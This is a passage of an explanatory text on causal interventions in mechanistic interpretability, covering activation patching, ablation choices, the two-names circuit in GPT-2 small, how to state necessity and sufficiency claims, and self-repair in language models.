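# Matching interventions to causal claims in mechanistic interpretability

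## How researchers intervene on a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Most of the work concerns large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside such a model, so even its builders cannot tell from the design why it gives a particular answer. Researchers therefore change some part of the model's internal activity while it processes a text and observe the effect on the output. From the result, they may conclude that the part is necessary for the behaviour, that it is sufficient, that its effect carries over to other texts, or that the network has a certain internal structure.

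### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. This running sum, kept separately at every token position, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

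$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. The stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the output of every part that has added to it so far. The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, so the sum is slightly idealised. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can replace one term with another and let the rest of the computation run.

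Several attention heads working in parallel produce the attention term. For each token position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies a transformed mixture of the vectors there into the current position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head "attends to" it. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position by itself. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. A component is any part that researchers can change separately, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single direction in the space of activations. Activations are the values a component produces on a particular text, so they vary between texts, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

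At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a further formula turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. After "The Colosseum is in", that could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally, such as one that favours city names in general. It is also close to additive, like the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, a change that merely damages the model can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer, which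 raises the difference even if the right answer's logit has not risen. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

### Why observation is not enough

The easiest way to study activations is to read them without changing them. Researchers often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether the main verb is in the past tense, from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later parts of the network use it.

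In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the gap with sentence encoders, small networks from before the transformer era, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They restricted one version of the training data to sentences with a past-tense main verb, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders about as well as from encoders trained on ordinary data. In one architecture, accuracy was 82.8% with the restricted data and 82.9% with the ordinary data, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. When training started from random vectors and used the full data, accuracy in that architecture fell to about 61%.

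Much larger models show the same thing. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open-weight models to count repeated items and trained a linear readout that recovered the count from the final token position. But when they overwrote the count that the readout recovered with other values, the answers stayed the same at essentially every site they tried. Replacing the whole final-layer state with the state from another prompt did carry over that prompt's answer, or at least its first token. In three of the six models, shifting the count at all the item positions also changed the answer, from the middle layers onward.

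*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what drives a model's output. It tested a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The activations were split into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring directions. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data the contrast was in the same direction but weaker (12% against 8.5%).

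One remedy is to turn the probe into an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the probed property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged result still proves little, because another copy of the information may remain elsewhere. They recommend using probes to detect information and generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses causally.

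### One activation patch, step by step

The standard causal test is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. A researcher might use these prompts to test whether a certain MLP layer carries information about which landmark the text names.

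1. **Save.** Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store the output of that MLP layer. This is the source run.
2. **Overwrite.** Start a run on "The Colosseum is in". When the computation reaches the layer, discard its output and insert the stored one. This is the base run, the one being altered.
3. **Rerun.** Let all later components compute as usual from the altered state.
4. **Compare.** Set the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" beside those of an unaltered run on the same prompt.

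The researcher then repeats the procedure for every layer or head of interest. If a patch moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. These patches will not reveal components that handle what the prompts have in common, such as the English language or the need for a place name, however important those components are. To find where the model stores the language of the text, the researcher would instead patch from an Italian version of the sentence.

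Researchers also label prompts as clean or corrupted. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a matched prompt that does not. If the behaviour is answering "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. The patch above is then an example of noising, in which the researcher writes a corrupted activation into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher writes a clean activation into a corrupted run to find what restores it. The source supplies the activation and the base receives it, so the clean prompt is the base in noising and the source in denoising. The two directions can give quite different results for the same component.

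To compare results across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the outcome of a denoising patch:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the behaviour completely. With invented numbers: if the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

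### The two-names task in GPT-2 small

Much of what the field knows about these experiments comes from a single case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The subject, "John", is a plausible wrong answer. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

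A circuit is a set of components, with their connections, said to produce a behaviour. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Wang and colleagues named 26 of these 144 heads as the circuit for the task. They traced it backwards from the output, mostly by path patching, which alters only the route from one component to another. According to them, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Head numbers give the layer, then the head, both counted from zero.

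| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10; 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute much more to the answer once the name movers are gone |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering its score |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated subject |
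| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |

Heads that share a label do not always behave alike. Wang and colleagues classed as backups the eight otherwise unassigned heads whose effect passed a 2% threshold, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only the first four backups in the table behave much like name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured the 26 heads again and found the backup pattern in five of the eight. The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed.

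GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards, but researchers keep using it because they have studied its heads both individually and in combination. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Testing single heads on the intact model would not have revealed this backup effect, which *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) and *ObserverBench* (2026) have since reproduced with similar group removals. The other models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) are about a hundred times larger, but the paper also uses GPT-2 small because earlier work had already established which head does what. The circuit is so well known that an automated researcher tested on it may recall the answer instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists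 the main heads by number. The circuit also may not carry over to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the output do not attend to the two names at all.

### What to write in

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value. Researchers have used several such values, and Heimersheim and Nanda compare the resulting types of ablation with the two directions of patching. Resample ablation is another name for noising.

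| Method | What goes in | Over what | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The activation in a clean run | What breaks the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | The activation in a clean run | What breaks the behaviour |
| Resample ablation (noising) | The activation from a corrupted run | The activation in a clean run | What breaks the behaviour |
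| Denoising | The activation from a clean run | The activation in a corrupted run | What restores the behaviour |

A component's output may hover around some nonzero value on every text, and later components may depend on that constant, so setting the output to zero can disrupt them. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and used averages over a set of prompts instead. Averaging removes whatever varies across the prompts but keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit detects, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

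Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to replace a component's activations with those from another input. They cite the argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach in normal use. However, on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, their automatic search did poorly with activations from other inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. The effect of "removing" a component is therefore defined only when the replacement is specified.

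### The corrupted prompt decides what the patch traces

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda start from an IOI prompt whose names run "John and Mary … John", so that the answer is "Mary", and list several corruptions, each of which isolates a different property. (The descriptions here follow their example sentences.)

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Its answer | What the patch traces |
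|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents which names they are |
| The other name repeats | John and Mary … Mary | John | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| The two names trade places throughout | Mary and John … Mary | John | The identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| No name repeats | John and Mary … Alice | None | Whatever depends on a name occurring twice |
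| Three new names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task |

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the four S-inhibition heads shows how much this matters. They patched the heads' output from altered sentences into ordinary ones, where the logit difference was 3.55. When the altered sentences had random new names in the same positions, the difference fell to 2.45. When they kept the same names but swapped the first two, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. The heads carry two signals, one about which name repeats and a stronger one about where that name first appeared. Random names disturb the first signal and the swap disturbs the second, so a test with random names alone would have made the heads' influence look modest.

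Instead of designing a corrupted prompt, some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Noise produced a sharp peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in another subject. On the IOI task, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" back to the first, but noise largely removed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda attribute these results to noise putting the model into states unlike any that ordinary text produces. They recommend swapping tokens, though they don't call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

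For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda advise making only a small change between the prompts, since that narrows down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

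## Stating the claim before choosing the experiment

Ablation, noising and denoising support different claims, so the right choice depends on which claim a researcher wants to make. These claims fall into four kinds, each illustrated below with head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers in the two-names task. The percentages in the examples are invented.

- A necessity claim: the behaviour fails, or weakens by a stated amount, without the component. *Replacing head 9.9's output with its average lowers the logit difference by at least 10%.*
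- A sufficiency claim: the component restores the behaviour in a stated background, or a circuit produces it alone. *Copying head 9.9's clean output into a corrupted run restores at least 20% of the logit difference.*
- A transfer claim: the component's state has the same effect in a new prompt, task or setting. *Head 9.9's output from a sentence whose answer is "Mary" also raises the score of "Mary" in a question about who owns a coat.*
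- A structural claim: the components connect in a stated way, or together carry out a stated algorithm. *Head 9.9 uses the output of the S-inhibition heads to choose which name to copy.*

| Claim | Intervention that tests it | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate or noise the component in a clean run | With this replacement, the behaviour weakens by the measured amount on these prompts | The component can produce the behaviour |
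| Sufficiency of a component | Denoise the component in a corrupted run | Restoring it recovers the measured share of the behaviour in that background | The component works alone, or the model needs it |
| Sufficiency of a circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The circuit produces the measured share of the behaviour alone | No other circuit would do, or no smaller one |
| Transfer | Copy the component's activation into a new prompt, task or setting, alongside control copies | The state has the same effect in the settings tested | It has that effect elsewhere |
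| Structure | Patch single connections, or make swaps whose outcome a proposed algorithm predicts | The connection carries the effect, or the algorithm predicts the tested swaps | No other wiring or algorithm fits as well |

Sufficiency has two rows because a denoised component still runs inside the full model. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), recovery after such a patch does not prove that the patched heads could perform the task as a separate subnetwork. Structural claims carry the further risk that an intervention can succeed by a route the unmodified model does not use, as a counterexample in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates.

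Evidence for one causal claim does not establish another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the most favourable case, removing a few heads damaged the model's time arithmetic, and restoring the leading head's own activation repaired most of the damage. But moving that head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt did not specifically transfer addition.

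### Six things a claim must fix

The claim "Head 9.9 moves the right name to the output" is not yet testable because it leaves six things unspecified, and its meaning depends on each.

One part of a causal claim is the component it is about. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads end to end and multiplies the result by a single matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that "removed" a head by zeroing a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when every number in the slice already mixes all twelve heads. The correct version zeroes the slice before the multiplication. Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the two sets of effects were almost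 uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

The researcher must also state whether the claim is about one head or a set of heads. The results of *Causal Head Gating* (2025) suggest that what a head does depends on the configuration of the other heads. Removing head 9.9 while its backups still work is a different test from removing head 9.9 and its backups together.

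The meaning of "without the head" depends on what replaces the head's output. Zeros remove everything head 9.9 writes, while the head's output on a prompt with the same pattern but different names changes only the information about the names. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference set of inputs among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

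A causal claim also applies to a particular population of prompts. The two-names task has two standard templates, which differ in whether the right name comes first or second in the opening clause. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that head 9.9 acted as a name mover in both, but the signals involved differed. At the position receiving the information, they had negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The claim that head 9.9 moves the name therefore holds for both templates, but a more detailed claim about how it does so may hold for only one.

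Whether a claim is true can depend on the output measure alone. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions cannot fall below 0%, so by that measure no head could be necessary for them. On the copying task, removing a head might make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the right answer can still change in both cases, which is why Huang used it to select heads.

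The size of an effect matters because removing almost anything changes the output a little. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying problems and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average for randomly drawn heads was 0.029. The claim that the five heads matter for copying is therefore well supported, but the claim that they are specifically for copying is not, at least in GPT-2 small. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on the additions by only 0.139, and about 8% of the random draws had a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference for the chosen heads shrank to 0.056.

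Researchers must specify whether a causal claim is about single inputs or an average over inputs. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 4 on half the prompts and raises it by 4 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the head has a large effect on every prompt.

With all six fixed, the sentence might read: "Replacing head 9.9's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names lowers the mean logit difference, over both templates of the two-names task, by at least 10%." This names an estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. What a researcher gets from a limited number of runs is an estimate of it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the estimands behind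 many interpretability scores in one form:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input from a stated population $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated population $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score of the resulting run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimand $\theta$ is the average score over both populations. In a test of one head with one replacement rule, $I$ is fixed. Other tests swap each of a network's internal variables with probability $p$. Asiaee points out that $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$ correspond to different claims, because the explanation must hold up under much more severe disruption at $p = 0.5$. For a claim about a single input $x_0$ and a single intervention $i$, the estimand is $Y(x_0, i)$, with no averaging.

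### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Claims on higher rungs need stronger evidence, and evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to support a claim on the next. An earlier taxonomy, *What's your Use Case?*, used this hierarchy to divide interpretability into separate claims, each with its own method of evaluation. Joshi and colleagues explain the rungs using the example of refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request.

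An association claim is that certain activations occur together with refusal. To test it, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and checks whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict the outcome $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If they do, the researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

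An intervention tests whether changing the activations changes refusal. The researcher overwrites $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$, runs the rest of the model, and compares the refusal rate with that of the unaltered model. In Pearl's notation the new rate is $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" marks a value that someone set rather than observed. If the rates differ, the researcher can claim that intervening on $h$ changes refusal under the tested conditions. The difference does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

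A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. Suppose the model complied with a particular jailbreak prompt $x_0$, and the researcher asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that one pass through the model, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

The ladder shows what kind of evidence a question needs, but that evidence may still fit several answers. An estimand is identifiable if enough of the available kind of evidence would settle its value. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. No amount of looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will tell them apart, but a magnet will. A probe for refusal has the same problem. If activations at a layer predict refusal, the layer may be causing it, or an earlier layer may be representing something else that affects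 both the activations and refusal. More probe data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an intervention can.

A researcher can easily identify the average effect of a stated intervention on stated prompts by running the intervention. Identifying "the mechanism" is much harder, because several different circuits may pass the same tests.

### What "necessary" means

Researchers disagree about which intervention supports a claim of necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda infer necessity from noising. If patching in a corrupted activation breaks the behaviour, they say the clean activation was "necessary to maintain" it. Denoising shows what was "sufficient to restore" the behaviour, and neither result implies the other. Quirke instead infers necessity from ablation, setting a head's output to zero at every position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,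 similarly holds that ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution". The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same head. If a head supplies something that the clean and corrupted prompts share, zeroing it may break the behaviour while noising leaves it intact.

Joshi and colleagues think that neither kind of average is enough. For them, necessity is a counterfactual about a specific input:

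$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The counterfactual claim is that the output on input $x_0$ would have been different if the components $S$ had been zero. They argue that patching experiments establish only a difference between averages, and that the counterfactual needs "a structural model specifying what is held fixed". They write that counterfactual claims in general remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", but they regard running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

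They are right about averages, as the head with effects of +4 and −4 shows. Their claim that ordinary patching cannot establish the counterfactual is weaker. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because nobody can return a patient to last week and withhold the drug, and because much about the patient is unknown. Pearl's method for such cases has three steps, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats as the definition of a counterfactual. Abduction infers the unobserved background conditions from what happened, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction works out the result with the background held fixed.

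In a neural network, the background is the prompt, which the researcher already has. Asiaee notes that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention give a fixed output. Huang repeated three complete sets of experiments and got byte-identical result files, apart from the time stamp. Abduction therefore amounts to keeping the same prompt, and two runs are enough to check whether the inequality above holds, one normal and one with $S$ set to zero.

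Joshi and colleagues apply the three steps to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". They say standard patching performs the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require. But the network itself can serve as that model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a standard view, in which the network's own functions serve as the causal laws. Mueller, who co-wrote the Joshi paper, had made a similar point earlier in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), writing that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. Mueller uses "counterfactual" broadly, for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. Joshi and colleagues'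 own classification of methods also puts patching on the third rung when it concerns a single prompt.

Some counterfactuals do remain out of reach, for several different reasons.

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. To test whether a particular reply would have been different without a certain head, researchers have to hold those random draws fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention but disagree about such counterfactuals, because there are many ways to draw from the same probabilities. They assume one particular way and infer which random values could have produced the observed text. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the draws should count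 as truly random. If so, researchers can learn what the model might have replied to a different prompt by running it on that prompt. They can avoid the dispute by measuring logits, which the model computes before sampling, or by recording the random seed and sampling code to replay the draws.

The phrase "without head 9.9" doesn't specify what value replaces the head's output, or whether the backup heads may respond to the change or the researcher freezes them. Each version of the question has an exact answer, so the demand to specify what stays fixed is justified here. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an even more basic ambiguity. One can force a variable to a new value and keep the background, or ask what different background would have produced that value. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) takes the second approach with neurons. It changes the input and runs the unaltered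 network, instead of overwriting the neuron.

Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Neither throw was necessary, since the other would have broken the bottle, but the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown. Two attention heads could be redundant in the same way, and removing them one at a time would reveal neither. Finding every such group means testing combinations of heads, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations, too many to test. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, though backup heads were well documented.

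The claim "Had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" is about a concept, and nobody has labelled the activations that represent that concept. Rerunning the model cannot test the claim until someone has identified them. The scepticism of Joshi and colleagues is most persuasive for claims of this kind.

A claim that a component is necessary for a given prompt is testable if it specifies what replaces the component and what stays fixed. A necessity claim about a population of prompts is also legitimate, but an average effect across those prompts doesn't establish necessity for each one.

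### Translating common verbs

Papers rarely use the words "necessary" or "sufficient" to state their findings. They say that a component encodes, mediates, computes or controls something, and such verbs can mean more than one of the four claims.

| Verb | What it may rest on | Which claim it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes | A probe recovers the information | None of the four, if it means only this; structural, if it means that later components read the information from there |
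| Mediates | Patching the component changes the output | Necessity (from noising) or sufficiency (from denoising), for the difference between the two prompts; structural, if it also names a route |
| Computes | Ablating or patching the component changes the output | Structural: the component carries out a stated step on its inputs, which these tests alone do not show |
| Controls | Adding a vector to the activations shifts the behaviour | Sufficiency on the tested prompts; transfer, if the sentence names no prompts |

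When Joshi and colleagues compared the language of 50 papers with the papers' methods, they placed "mediates" on the intervention rung and the other three verbs on the counterfactual rung. The object of the verb matters too. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, the vector controls refusal on those prompts. Saying that it controls the model's concept of harm is a structural claim, because it assumes that the model itself uses that direction to represent harm. Similarly, writing "the circuit for refusal" instead of "a circuit for refusal" suggests that there is only one.

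## Testing whether a component is necessary

To test a necessity claim, researchers ablate the component in a clean run and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A single ablation can mislead because other components may compensate, making an important component look unnecessary, or because the replacement value may damage the model so broadly that an irrelevant component looks necessary. The procedure below includes checks for both errors.

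1. Choose the replacement value, and the prompts it comes from, before seeing any results.
2. Ablate the component with that value in clean runs.
3. Measure the damage to the target behaviour over the stated population of prompts.
4. Measure the damage to behaviours that the component should have nothing to do with.
5. Repeat with other components of the same type and size.
6. Ablate the component together with its likely backups, and compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate effects.

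### Choosing the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which overwriting a component can hurt performance: deletion, which removes information that later layers needed, and spoofing, which gives them wrong information. For example, if a head's new output comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob, later layers may process a sentence about Mary and John as though Alice were in it. They may also receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, and respond erratically. A necessity claim is about deletion, but an ablation measures both effects together, in proportions that depend on the replacement.

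| Replacement | What it takes away | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Damage from unfamiliar internal states passes for evidence of necessity |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts | A contribution that is the same on every prompt goes unnoticed |
| Output from another text (resampling) | This text's content, with another's in its place | Damage from wrong content passes for damage from missing content |
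| Optimal constant | Whatever no single constant can supply | The same omission as with the mean, and a constant that fits the test prompts too closely |

Replacing a component's output with zeros can also change the size of the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its mean output, and on 90.66% when they used its outputs from other texts. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised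 the right token's logit, even though the head had been pushing it up. They suggest either avoiding zeros or freezing the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

The mean is gentler on average, but its strength differs from prompt to prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron takes the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Any replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose:

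$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, and −1 is its value on the other statement in the pair. A dose of 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. For example, if the neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = -3$, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing the signal. The neuron's average over a balanced set of statements is near the midpoint for most pairs, but when a pair's two values are close together, $\Delta$ is small and even the average can be a large dose.

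Li and Janson propose a replacement that keeps spoofing to a minimum. Optimal ablation sets the component to whichever constant harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The average $L$ under $a^*$ is no higher than under any other replacement that ignores the prompt, because such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw of constants, and the average over a random draw cannot be lower than the value for the best single constant.

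Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the two-names task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute the extra damage from the older methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage those methods measured for a typical component did not come from missing information. Optimal ablation's results were also the closest to those from replacing each head's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Their rank correlation with that test was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for means and 0.590 for zeros.

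Optimal ablation can still miss a component the model needs. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt in the population, the best constant is that vector, and the measured damage is zero. Optimal ablation therefore tests only whether the model needs the variation in a component's output. Zero ablation would detect the constant contribution, but with more spoofing. Because the replacement constant is trained, researchers should also measure the damage on different prompts from those used to fit it.

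### Why an important component can look unnecessary

In self-repair, other components partly compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They computed two effects at the final token for every attention and MLP layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 alternative prompts.

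In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later layers that relied on the missing output. Removing an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more than before, which is the Hydra effect of the title. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. (The paper's 92% figure is the share of variance that compensation explains at one layer, not the share of the loss it restores.) The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the general cause cannot be dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a possibility.

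Rushing and Nanda looked for the effect in single heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on the right token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Part of it came from the shrinking divisor described above, which made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat that number as only a rough indication. Another part came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the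 head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

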